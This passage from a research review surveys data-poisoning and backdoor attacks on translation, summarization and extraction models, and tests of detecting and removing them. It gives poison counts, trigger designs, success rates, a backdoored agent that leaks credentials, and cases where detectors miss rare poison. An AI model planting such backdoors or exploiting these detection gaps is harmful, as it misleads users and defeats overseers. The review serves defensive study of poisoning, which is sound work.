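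Oddly, the 3% result occurred when the fine-tuning data held eight honest examples, not when it held fewer. With four or fewer, the models often failed to produce the word "immigrants" at all, so they could not produce "illegal immigrants" either. With eight, they produced the word again and occasionally the poisoned phrase, which mostly disappeared with 16 or more. Some of the near-zero results therefore reflect models that had stopped producing the word rather than models that had learned to translate it correctly.

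The 3% figure should be treated with caution for two more reasons. It is an average over 13 amounts of poison, so the rate could have been much higher than 3% for the most heavily poisoned model and zero for the lightly poisoned ones. The second training set was also almost twice as large as the first, whereas developers now usually fine-tune on far less text than they pretrain on, and a short fine-tuning run may erase less of the planted behavior. Some backdoors that other teams planted in chatbots survived further clean training.

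### Protecting a phrase with verified pairs

The collision results suggest that an owner who knows which phrases matter could protect them by having someone check a set of translations containing each phrase and adding these to the training data before any poison arrives. Xu and colleagues recommend this, and their runs with added honest pairs support it. They did not separately test it against an attacker who knew about the defense and responded to it.

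The verified pairs have to be in the data for the last stage of training, because the honest pairs in the first stage helped so little. Xu and colleagues advise people who fine-tune someone else's model to include enough honest examples of any sensitive phrase, and to pay special attention to terms that appear in their data but only rarely.

Verified pairs force an attacker to use more poisoned pairs, but they don't rule out an attack. In the large system, 6,356 clean examples limited an attack with 512 poisoned pairs to a success rate of 0.9%, but did not stop one with 4,096. The owner also has to guess which phrases an attacker would choose and pay a translator to check examples of each. This is feasible for a few hundred important names, but much less so for every word an attacker might target.

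### Back-translation and English-only text

In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who supplies only text in the target language. The attack relies on back-translation, a standard way to make up for a shortage of translated text. For example, a developer building a German-to-English system might have plenty of English text with no German version. The developer uses a reverse model to translate that English into German, then trains the main system on the resulting pairs. Only the German is machine-made, so the main system learns to produce the English as it was originally written.

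An attacker can therefore publish English sentences that insult someone and hope that the developer collects them. This usually fails because the reverse model translates the insult too. If both sentences call Einstein dopey, the pair is accurate and does no harm. But reverse models sometimes drop a word. If the German sentence loses "dopey" and the English one keeps it, the system learns to add the insult when it translates German sentences about Einstein.

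The team compared poisoned sentences made by ordinary insertion, without regard to the reverse model's output, with sentences chosen because a reverse model dropped the added word. In the smaller experiment, they combined 200,000 translated pairs with 200,000 English sentences and added 1,024 poisoned sentences. They counted a test as a success if the added word appeared anywhere in the translation, a looser standard than the exact match used in the other 2021 study.

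| Targeted word | Added word | Occurrences of the targeted word in clean data | Success, ordinary insertion | Success, selected sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh | madman | 14 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Albert Einstein | dopey | 21 | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| cigarette | wholesome | 77 | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth | flat | 342 | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Collisions again explain much of the pattern. "Earth" and "flat" are common words, so the model had many unpoisoned examples of each, and ordinary insertion hardly worked. Selection made the biggest difference for these two words. With only 64 poisoned sentences, ordinary insertion succeeded less than 10% of the time for all four words.

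In the larger experiment, with 5 million translated pairs and 5 million English sentences, the same 1,024 poisoned sentences made up 0.02% of the English-only text and 0.01% of all the training data. Ordinary insertion succeeded 0.7% of the time against "Albert Einstein". The selected sentences worked far better and had a clear effect once there were at least 256 of them. The attack did not require access to the owner's reverse model. The poisoned system's BLEU score was 33.5, compared with 33.1 for the clean system.

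As a defense, Wang and colleagues repeated the clean translated pairs during training so that they counted for more than the back-translated ones. In the small experiment, this gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. In the large one, with the clean pairs weighted eight times as heavily, ordinary insertion failed completely, but the selected sentences still succeeded 43% of the time. Unlike adding verified pairs for a particular phrase, this method does not require the owner to guess the target.

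Back-translation helps only attackers who write in the language the system translates into. An Arabic-speaking group whose messages a service translates into English would seldom benefit, because it would seldom write in English. It could benefit if the service also trained a model to write Arabic.

Neither 2021 study tested a case where the adversary writes only the source sentence and an honest translator supplies the target. These attacks should not work in that case, because a faithful translation gives the model no wrong answer to copy. A dishonest translator would give the adversary control of the target again, and Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

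### Poison that spreads between languages

Many translation systems handle dozens of languages in a single model, and what the model learns from one language can improve its translation of another, especially one with little translated text. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the effects of poisoned data could spread the same way, from a language pair that few developers can check to one with plenty of good data.

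The experiments used models trained to translate in all 30 directions among English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. The clean training data contained 98.78 million pairs. The attacker added 1,024 poisoned pairs, about 0.001% of the total, to the Malay–Javanese data, writing both sides of each pair, and left the Indonesian–English data unchanged. The effect was then tested on Indonesian-to-English translation.

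The attack succeeded on 13% to 20% of the Indonesian test sentences, depending on how the team had built the poisoned pairs. The rate was 13% to 14% when the poisoned pairs were in Malay and Javanese. It was 17% and 20% in the runs where they were Indonesian and English sentences misfiled in the Malay–Javanese data. These higher rates are less surprising because the model had seen the wrong translation in the languages under attack. In Malay-to-Javanese translation, the various attacks succeeded 14% to 40% of the time.

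Adding poisoned pairs raised the success rate for Malay-to-Javanese and Indonesian-to-Javanese translation, but in other directions the rate stayed at roughly 20% to 30%. An attacker could therefore use a neglected language to affect a well-guarded one, but on this evidence could not make occasional mistranslations reliable just by adding more pairs.

Collisions occur across languages too. In a test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the attack on Indonesian-to-English translation succeeded 32% of the time for nouns that exist only in Indonesian, and 19% for nouns shared with Malay, because correct examples of a shared word appear in more of the data. Replacing one number with another succeeded only 3% of the time. Most languages in the study write digits identically, so the training data contained a vast number of correct pairs in which a number stays the same. The same attack succeeded 36% of the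 time in Malay-to-Javanese translation, however.

The spread also depended on the script. When Wang and colleagues poisoned Tamil–Javanese pairs using Tamil trigger words, the attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time for that pair, about 62% for Tamil into English or Indonesian, and never for English into Indonesian. Tamil was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script, so its trigger words never appeared in text in the other languages. By the same logic, poison in one Arabic dialect could affect how a model handles another dialect that shares the trigger word, though none of these studies tested Arabic.

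Readers of the poisoned model's translations would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Native speakers rated 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian on a ten-point scale. In Malay, average accuracy was 7.6 for the poisoned model and 7.7 for a clean one. In Indonesian, the averages were 7.1 and 7.4, respectively.

Wang and colleagues concede that Malay–Javanese is not a truly low-resource pair and that six languages are few compared with the hundreds some systems cover. Jun Wang, Benjamin Rubinstein and Trevor Cohn worked on both 2021 studies and this one, so most of the detailed evidence on poisoned translation data comes from a single group. That evidence would be stronger if an unrelated team had repeated the main experiments.

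### Large language models as translators

All these experiments used models that only translate. In 2024, Wang and colleagues left out large language models, partly because they were then worse at translating between many languages, especially low-resource ones, and partly because they were so expensive to train. No known published test trains a current language model on a large clean translation set with a small number of poisoned pairs mixed in. It is unknown whether 32 pairs would affect such a model as they did the 2019 system.

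In the closest recent work on such backdoors, *OPBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two current models, Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next and Mistral Small 4, to slant their translations of product reviews for or against chosen products. The models did this only when the original wording allowed more than one fair translation, and produced the intended slant in at least 94% of those cases. AI inspectors rarely noticed anything wrong, even when they could read the model's reasoning. The results show that a current model can learn a mistranslation much subtler than "stop" for "help". However, the team built the entire training set, including the target side, so the success rates don't show whether a few poisoned pairs in an otherwise clean corpus would be enough.

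Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, tested a setting closer to military use. Their tampered English-to-Ukrainian models swapped friend and foe in up to 85% of the relevant terms in synthetic battlefield messages. In their scenario, the attacker trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download, which is a different threat from poisoned text in captured files. They also used older translation models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, not general chatbots.

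*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data that switch the output from English to French or German. This task is close to translation, but as in the language-switching tests by Souly and colleagues, the model has to change the language it writes in and does not have to mistranslate a given sentence.

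It is also unclear whether poison spreads between languages in large language models as it did in the multilingual systems. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes earlier work in which poisoning one or two languages gave GPT-4o a backdoor that worked in more than ten other languages, generally over 90% of the time. The reviewers ran their own test on other models, replacing 200 of 2,000 training examples in either English or Chinese, and found that the backdoor hardly transferred. Both experiments used models that follow instructions in several languages, and neither involved translation.

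## Experiments on summarization and extraction models

A poisoned summarization or extraction model can mislead readers without writing anything false, for example by dropping one meeting from a summary or one person from a list of names. Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to suspect the omission, because even good summaries and lists, unlike faithful translations, leave out most of the original.

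Researchers have trained summarization models to slant, invert or cut short their output, using a few hundred to tens of thousands of poisoned examples. They have not tested whether a fixed number of poisoned examples still works as the clean data grows. For extraction, the closest evidence on poisoned training data comes from classifiers, most of them old and small.

### What ROUGE misses

Developers usually grade summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores based on the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both. On a scale from 0 to 100, the usual form of ROUGE-1 is:

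ROUGE-1 = 100 × 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Three men carried the money to the village on Friday."

| Model's summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three men carried the money to the village on Sunday. | 9 | 90 |
| Three men carried the money to the village. | 8 | 89 |
| On Friday, three men brought cash to the village. | 7 | 74 |

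The only summary that is both complete and correct gets the lowest ROUGE score. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out in *Spinning Language Models* (2021) that neither ROUGE nor BLEU, the equivalent score for translation, measures truthfulness.

ROUGE does fall when a model leaves out important content from most documents. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, replaced characters near the start of news articles with lookalikes from other alphabets. BART, an older summarization model, then included the opening sentences in 14.4% of its summaries, down from 87.4%, and its ROUGE-1 score fell from 32.5 to 16.2. This attack changes the documents being summarized and involves no poisoned training data.

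A backdoor would have a much smaller effect on the average score. If one test document in a thousand contained the trigger, the average would drop by about 0.1% even if the model scored zero on that document.

### A favorable slant toward one name

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried to make a model write positive summaries of any article that mentioned a chosen word, such as a person's or company's name. They used a version of BART with 140 million parameters and a training set of 204,045 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. In their main attack, the attacker controls the training process. A second model scores how positive each summary sounds, and training uses that score to push BART toward positive wording when the article contains the chosen word.

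When the article contained the trigger, the share of summaries that the judging model rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The score sometimes rose. In one example, the reference summary described mounds of waste left by Scotland's old shale mines. The untampered model's summary was about the area's remaining mining communities and scored 32.1, while the tampered model's summary referred to "a strong sense of optimism about the future" and scored 37.3.

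Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested whether poisoned data alone could pass on the slant. They had the tampered model summarize articles containing the trigger and kept the summaries that were positive enough and had a ROUGE-1 score of at least 30. They added the resulting 79,960 poisoned pairs to the original training set. A clean model fine-tuned on the mixture wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of the articles with the trigger, with a ROUGE-1 score of 40.6.

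The poisoned pairs made up 28% of that mixture, far more than most writers of captured documents could supply. But the experiment tested only that amount, so a much smaller one might also have worked. In 2021, the researchers thought this kind of poisoning would be difficult because someone would have to write the slanted summaries by hand. Chatbots can now write them, and Thota and Nilizadeh used GPT-3.5 to rewrite a thousand summaries for each of their two datasets.

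### Output that stops at a name

Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested a more direct form of omission. They trained translation and summarization models to stop writing when they reached a particular surname, using poisoned examples whose target text had an end-of-output marker in place of the name.

The summarization experiment used a larger version of BART, fine-tuned on 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with 0.2% of the article-summary pairs (about 570) poisoned. In the English-to-German translation tests, the behavior depended on the name's position. When the name was the second word of a tweet, the translation stopped exactly at the name 88% of the time. The rate was 53% when the name was the fourth word and 0% when it was the first.

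A summary that ended early, but at the end of a sentence, would often be harder to notice than a translation that broke off mid-sentence, because it would simply look short. Chen and colleagues also trained BART to say that it could not summarize the text when the trigger appeared. An analyst with hundreds of files to read might mistake that for an ordinary software failure and move on.

Chen and colleagues' translation experiments also give a little evidence on whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters. About 1,000 poisoned pairs among 1 million English–Czech pairs made the model insert a chosen word in 88.7% of tests. About 900 among 4.5 million English–German pairs did so in 90.3%, although their share of the data was a fifth as large. This fits the fixed-count finding, but the languages and the inserted words differed. The Czech attack also succeeded in 81.4% of tests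 with only about 200 pairs, so most of the effect was present well below 1,000. The same comparison isn't possible for summaries because Chen and colleagues used only one summarization dataset.

### Inverted summaries without a trigger

Thota and Nilizadeh used no trigger in their poisoning experiments and aimed to make the model reverse the meaning of whatever it summarized. They fine-tuned three older models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets. One pairs groups of news articles with human-written summaries, and the other does the same for groups of scientific abstracts.

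The researchers chose which examples to poison using influence functions, which estimate how much altering or removing a training example would change a model's predictions. They then replaced the summaries of the most influential examples with versions that reversed the sentiment. For example, where the unemployment rate had dropped to 8.2%, the poisoned summary read "increased to 8.2%". In separate runs, they used summaries with added abusive content.

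Between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned. Adding 100 inverted summaries (5% of the data) changed the output slightly, and 600 (30%) strongly skewed all three models. Abusive summaries had a noticeable effect only when there were more than about 300 of them.

Thota and Nilizadeh also used one model to choose which examples to poison and then trained a different model on the poisoned dataset. The table gives the percentage of summaries with inverted sentiment, as a range over the pairs of models.

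| Poisoned examples out of 2,000 | News, inverted summaries | Science, inverted summaries | News, abusive summaries | Science, abusive summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (10%) | 18–59% | 6–13% | 4–5% | 2–5% |
| 400 (20%) | 64–80% | 34–64% | 7–8% | 4–7% |
| 600 (30%) | 83–89% | 75–81% | 28–38% | 11–36% |
| 800 (40%) | 86–91% | 81–86% | 59–69% | 53–69% |
| 1,000 (50%) | 88–94% | 84–88% | 73–78% | 74–83% |

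These counts are probably not minimums, since the study did not search for the smallest number that worked. They also do not apply directly to captured material, because the attacker in the study could inspect the model and choose the most influential examples from the whole dataset, and the author of a captured document can do neither.

The inverted output was also crude. After training on 200 inverted summaries, a model wrote "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books" about a London book theft. It also negated nearly every other detail, and even wrote that a dealer "does not tell Sky News" something that the summary then quoted, so anyone who read it would know that something was wrong.

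### Copying instead of rewriting

As a side effect of poisoning, the models began to copy sentences from the articles, whereas summarization models like these normally write new ones. BART began copying with 150 inverted summaries, and T5 and Pegasus with 200. Thota and Nilizadeh measured copying by matching each sentence in a summary with the most similar sentence in the source and averaging the similarity scores.

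They don't know why the models changed this way. Part of the effect could come from the measure, because a source sentence with "not" inserted still looks very similar to the original. If the shift is real, it could matter for captured documents, because a summary that copies its source passes on the author's wording, including any misleading emphasis that a rewritten summary might have toned down.

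### Diluting trigger-free poison

Every training set had 2,000 examples, so each additional poisoned summary replaced a clean one. The number and share of poisoned summaries therefore rose together, and the results can't show which mattered. The full news dataset has 44,972 training examples, and 400 poisoned summaries would make up less than 1% of it. No one has tested whether they would still invert most of the output.

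A few poisoned summaries without a trigger would probably not implant a behavior when mixed with clean summaries, because clean data greatly weakened trigger-free poison in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. Poisoned summaries that describe a single obscure organization favorably should be harder to dilute, since few clean summaries would mention it. The organization's name would in effect act as a trigger, as in the experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

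*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes a different kind of attack despite its similar name. The attack alters training texts so that a classifier mislabels one sentence the attacker chose in advance, without generally changing the model's behavior on ordinary inputs.

### When honest staff write the summaries

In all the experiments so far, the attacker controlled the target outputs. If a service's own linguists write the summaries, however, the adversary supplies only the documents. An honest linguist would not summarize a report of a theft by writing that no theft took place, so the adversary would need documents that teach the model something false even though every summary is correct.

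Researchers call this clean-label or correct-label poisoning and have mostly studied it in classifiers. Suppose linguists sort messages into important and unimportant, and a certain phrase appears only in messages they correctly mark as unimportant. A model trained on their work may learn to treat the phrase itself as a sign of unimportance, and then dismiss an important message that contains it. Someone who checked every label would find no mistakes. *Kallima* (2022) presents this agreement between text and label as a requirement for poison to get past human inspection.

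Attackers need many more poisoned documents when the labels are correct. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compares poison with false and correct labels in BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether movie reviews are positive. Fewer than 300 poisoned reviews brought the attack success rate to 100% when the labels were false, but it took close to 3,000 when they were correct.

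This is probably because the ordinary words in a positive review already explain its label, so the model can learn the label without relying much on the trigger. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tried to overcome this by putting triggers into texts that a model had classified wrongly or with low confidence. In many of their tests, the resulting attacks outperformed a leading clean-label method. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) had a language model rewrite texts in a distinctive style that served as the trigger. They also found that choosing which texts to poison made such attacks more effective.

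A document's author may be able to poison summaries written by honest staff more easily than translations. Translators have to reproduce every sentence, but people writing summaries leave out whatever seems minor, which the author can partly control. A model trained on many summaries that omit a subject might learn to omit it even where it is important. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

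### ProAttack and the claim of six examples

ProAttack, a method that keeps all the training labels correct, sometimes needed only six poisoned examples. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, used the wording of the instruction as the trigger. They put one version of the instruction before some texts from a single category and other versions before the rest of the training texts. The classifier learned to choose that category whenever the first version appeared.

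The figure of six comes from training sets of only 32 to 96 texts, so six examples were 6% to 19% of the data. On GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), the attack with six poisoned examples succeeded more than 95% of the time on four of the five datasets and 64% of the time on the fifth. On the other three models, success rates ranged from 34% to 100%. In the run that reached 100%, the model classified only 56% of ordinary movie reviews correctly, barely better than chance, so a service would be unlikely to deploy it.

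In larger datasets, Zhao and colleagues poisoned many more examples: 1,000 of 6,920 movie reviews, 1,000 of 11,915 social media posts and 9,000 of 128,000 news articles. The attack succeeded nearly every time. They varied the number of poisoned examples, but did not hold that number fixed while varying the amount of clean data. Their claim that six examples can be enough is therefore little evidence for or against the finding that the number needed stays fixed as the dataset grows.

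The researchers later extended the work to summaries of radiology reports. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (March 2026) reports high success rates on this task, with summary quality close to that of clean models. *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers*, from the lead researcher's university, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports that the model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when the trigger was present.

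A false "no treatment needed" hides the findings that a doctor most needs to see. Help Net Security gives no number of poisoned examples for the radiology test, and the figure of six applies to classification.

ProAttack also has limited implications for captured material because its trigger is the instruction given to the model. A service writes its own instructions, so whoever wrote a seized letter has no control over them. Zhao Shuai, the lead researcher, told Help Net Security that the practical danger comes from people using shared instruction templates and public datasets that someone has tampered with. A service that used such a template or dataset could be exposed, but a captured document alone would not create the problem.

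### Names, relations and events

No published study appears to have measured how many poisoned training examples it takes to corrupt named-entity recognition, relation extraction or event extraction, which are all information extraction tasks. Named-entity recognition finds names and labels them as people, organizations or places. Relation extraction identifies connections, such as who works for whom, and event extraction records what happened, when, where and to whom.

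*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) includes an attack on named-entity recognition, which the researchers tested on sentences from Reuters news articles. The attack involves no training and they needed only the dataset's test portion, so the experiment has no poison count to compare with the others.

The classifier experiments are the nearest substitute. Their findings about poisoned categories may carry over to some degree, because many older name-recognition systems classify each word as part of a person's name, part of a place name, not a name and so on. The match is loose, however, because a movie review gets one label, while every word in a sentence gets its own label, which can depend on the neighboring words. Newer systems often have a language model write out the names and dates as text, so they more closely resemble the summarization models, including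 the ones that learned to stop at a surname.

Honest staff probably protect extraction models better than summarization models. Whether a message contains a person's name is usually a matter of fact, so if a linguist lists every name, the model has no example from which to learn to skip one. The risk is greater when a service trains on lists that another model produced, because those lists may omit names without anyone having noticed.

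The usual test scores for extraction models would be no more help in detecting poisoning than ROUGE is for summaries. Developers often report recall, the percentage of the names in a test set that the model finds. If a clean model finds 1,800 of 2,000 names, its recall is 90%. A poisoned model that otherwise matched it but missed one particular person all six times he appeared would find 1,794 and score 89.7%. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily produce a difference that small.

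### The missing dilution test

Unlike Souly and colleagues' chatbot experiments, none of the summarization studies varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The models were also much smaller than the ones services could use today. The versions of BART, for example, had at most about 400 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model in the chatbot experiments.

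The fixed-count finding may well hold for summaries when the trigger is rare, because unrelated clean summaries would not contain it. But learning to leave out one kind of fact may take far more examples than learning to answer in German, because the model has to recognize the fact in many wordings.

A direct test would add the same few hundred poisoned summaries to sets of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 clean summaries and fine-tune a current model on each. It would need separate runs with and without a trigger, and with correct and false summaries. The researchers would also need to check which facts the model omitted, since ROUGE scores could stay almost the same even if it left out the most important one.

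## Tests of detection and removal

A service that suspects poisoning can look for it in the training data, the finished model's parameters or the model's output. Researchers have tested defenses of all three kinds, and several detected nearly every poisoned example or model in experiments. But most of those experiments used far heavier poisoning than a few hundred documents in a large corpus. Many of the defenses also need something that a service training on captured material may not have, such as a clean copy of the model or examples of the trigger.

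### Finding poisoned summaries by their influence

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tried to repair the summarization models they had poisoned in an earlier study. They used nine models, from the small T5 to Vicuna with 13 billion parameters, and six English datasets of news, encyclopedic articles and scientific papers. As before, the poison had no trigger. Besides inverted and abusive summaries, they tested summaries that changed one fact, such as a name or date, or slanted the portrayal of a demographic group.

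Their defense assumes that a poisoned pair pulls harder on the model than an ordinary one, because it teaches something that the clean pairs contradict. They measured the pull with influence functions, the same tool they had used in 2024 to choose which examples to poison. The influence of a training pair on a trusted test example is

influence = −(gradient of the test example) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the training pair)

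An example's gradient lists how much the model's error on that example would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training on a pair moves the parameters opposite to its gradient. The curvature term describes how sharply the error on the whole training set changes as the parameters move, and its inverse shrinks the movements that would raise that error most. The result estimates how much the error on the test example would change if the training pair were given more weight.

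If we ignore curvature in a model with only two parameters, a training pair with the gradient (−3, −4) has an influence of −(1 × −3 + 2 × −4) = 11 on a test example with the gradient (1, 2), so giving that pair more weight would make the model worse on the test example. A pair with the gradient (2, −1) has an influence of zero because its effects through the two parameters cancel out.

The exact calculation is too large for a real model, so Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation. They averaged each pair's influence over 1,000 clean documents, ranked the pairs by the size of this average and kept the top 20%. They then checked the meaning of these pairs. One model compared the sentiment of the summary and the document, another checked for toxic content, and a third estimated whether the document supported the summary's claims. A separate score compared how many negative descriptions each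 demographic group received. They flagged any pair that failed any check.

With 10% of the data poisoned, 86% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned, depending on the model and the type of poison. (The paper's abstract gives this precision as 85–92%.) The reported recall, the share of poisoned pairs found, is 84% to 94%. This cannot be the share of all poisoned pairs, because only 71% to 86% of them reached the top 20% in the first step. If it is the share of those that did, the whole process found about 60% to 80% of all poisoned pairs.

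If 2,000 of 20,000 pairs were poisoned, 400 to 800 poisoned pairs would therefore remain. These might do little without a trigger, since clean data dilutes untriggered poison, but 400 pairs with a rare trigger would be more than enough for several of the backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments.

### When poison is rare

Thota and Nilizadeh report poisoning 2.5% to 50% of their data, in training sets of 2,000 to 30,000 pairs. Some of the smaller sets held only a few hundred poisoned pairs; for example, 5% of 5,000 is 250. Souly and colleagues hid 250 documents in their largest pretraining run, but those made up only 0.00016% of the text, a share more than 15,000 times smaller than Thota and Nilizadeh's lowest.

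A detector's precision drops when poison is rare, even if it works as well as before. Suppose the top 20% always contains 80% of the poison, and the checks on meaning then flag 90% of the poisoned pairs they receive and one in 15 of the clean ones. These rates are close to the published results at 10% poisoning.

| Poisoned pairs | All pairs | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
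| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,440 | 160 | 90% |
| 250 | 20,000 | 180 | 253 | 42% |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 180 | 13,320 | 1% |

In the last case, linguists would have to read 13,500 pairs to find 180 poisoned ones. That is much less work than reading a million, so the method could still be worth using. However, it would miss 70 poisoned pairs, about twice as many as were needed to train Llama to comply with harmful requests.

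The method also needs a trusted clean set, which a service working with captured text may find hard to assemble. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating the pairs with the lowest influence as clean. Their results partly support this, since only 1% to 7% of the poisoned pairs ranked in the bottom 30%. When they tested poison designed to evade the defense, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% in the worst case.

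The checks on meaning either compare a summary with its document or look for particular kinds of harm. A check for factual support would probably pass a summary that leaves out one meeting, or an honest linguist's summary of a deceptive document. Continued pretraining uses the captured text itself, so there is no summary to compare.

### Training in reverse

After flagging suspicious pairs, Thota and Nilizadeh tried to remove the pairs' influence on the poisoned model. They reversed normal training, changing the parameters to increase the model's error on the flagged pairs. They did this for at most 50 steps and stopped early if the model's ROUGE-1 score on clean documents fell below 95% of its original value.

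The reverse training removed the poisoned behavior in 85.3% of cases on average, and ROUGE-1 fell by no more than half a point on the 100-point scale. The paper's most prominent result, that the training restored up to 96% of the original behavior, refers to the models' writing style. Poisoning had made the models copy sentences from the documents, and the reverse training restored most of their tendency to write new ones.

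Retraining without the poisoned pairs worked better than reverse training. It removed the behavior completely and took 18 minutes per run, while reverse training took 14 minutes, plus 14 to calculate influence. A service with a small fine-tuning set would therefore gain little by repairing the old model. Repair saved more time on the larger models, where calculating influence took about three hours once and each repair took about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining. Both methods require the defender to find the poisoned pairs first.

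### Testing a summarizer from its output

Thota and Nilizadeh also tried to detect poisoned models without seeing their training data. They made small changes to the opening sentences of documents, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and measured how much more often the model then left those sentences out of its summary. A model that omits them 10% of the time before the changes and 40% after gets a score of 3, because the increase is three times the original rate.

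Clean models averaged 3.0, and poisoned ones scored between 8.2 and 10.9. A cutoff of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly. The score rose with the amount of poison. The score of 8.2 came from models with 10% poisoned data, and a model with 1% might well fall below the cutoff. The test also measures a general change in how a model summarizes, which a backdoor with a rare trigger may not cause.

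### Four tests of a backdoored agent

Pallakonda and colleagues ran four detection tests on agents they had trained to send out a user's credentials in a chosen year. They compared these agents with clean agents trained on the same conversations without the poisoned versions.

| Test | What the defender needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands and the conversation | Caught every hidden command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
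| Make the output very random and watch for the hidden command | The model and a way to recognize the command | The command appeared in 2–4% of ordinary requests, and never with a clean model |
| Measure how far training moved the parameters | The original model and a clean one trained the same way | The poisoned models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean ones |
| Run safety and factual-accuracy benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model trained the same way | No reliable difference |

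Checking commands was the most practical method because it needed no access to the model. A small classifier screened each command in about 4 milliseconds and caught every hidden one, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. When a larger model reviewed the most suspicious cases in light of the conversation, false alarms fell to 1.73%. All the hidden commands were the same, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the method would catch a different one.

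A translation model issues no commands, so the nearest equivalent check would be a second model that compares each translation with its source. It would have to detect a wrong name or a missing date, which is harder to spot than a command that sends passwords to a stranger. The randomness test would also be difficult to apply, because Pallakonda and colleagues knew the exact text of the command, while a service would not know which mistranslation to look for.

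Measuring how the parameters moved requires a clean version of the suspect model, trained the same way but without the poisoned data. In this study, the attacker publishes the tampered model, and a model hub could in principle train a clean version from the published recipe. A service that trained on captured documents knows the recipe exactly but can't easily train a clean version, because it doesn't know which documents to leave out.

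About half the training data for these agents was poisoned. The data came from a pool of roughly 9,000 conversations, each with a clean and a poisoned version. The tests therefore do not show how well detection works when a model has learned its backdoor from close to the minimum number of examples.

### The TrojAI program

The most extensive official work on detection comes from IARPA, which also ran the MATERIAL program. IARPA began its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program (TrojAI) in 2020, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a series of contests in which research teams submitted software to tell poisoned models from clean ones. NIST ran the software on models the teams had not seen. The contests began with image classifiers, moved on to text tasks such as named-entity recognition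 and question answering, and later included large language models.

The program concentrated on finished models because many organizations use models that someone else trained, and they cannot see the training data. It did only limited work on finding poisoned examples in a corpus. But a service that trains its own models has the corpus and would naturally want to check it first.

Two methods dominated the contests. Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other clean and poisoned models for comparison, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

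Most contests used backdoors that worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues also report tests on weaker ones, which an attacker can implant with fewer poisoned examples. They scored the detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

Weaker backdoors made little difference for question-answering models, where the median score fell by less than 0.05. On language models, four teams had perfect scores when every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the decline precisely. Still, a service could not assume that a detector that scored perfectly on strong backdoors would find a weak one.

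False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can also develop shortcuts. An image classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass, for example, may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. Captured text probably contains many patterns that could create such shortcuts. If a courier's nickname occurs only in messages about one village, a model may connect the two even though nobody tried to poison it.

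The detectors also tended to overfit to the details of one contest and often needed considerable rework for a new type of model. Reese and colleagues conclude that there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods to be practical on today's largest language models. They list models above seven billion parameters among the areas the program did not adequately cover.

### Scanners for language models

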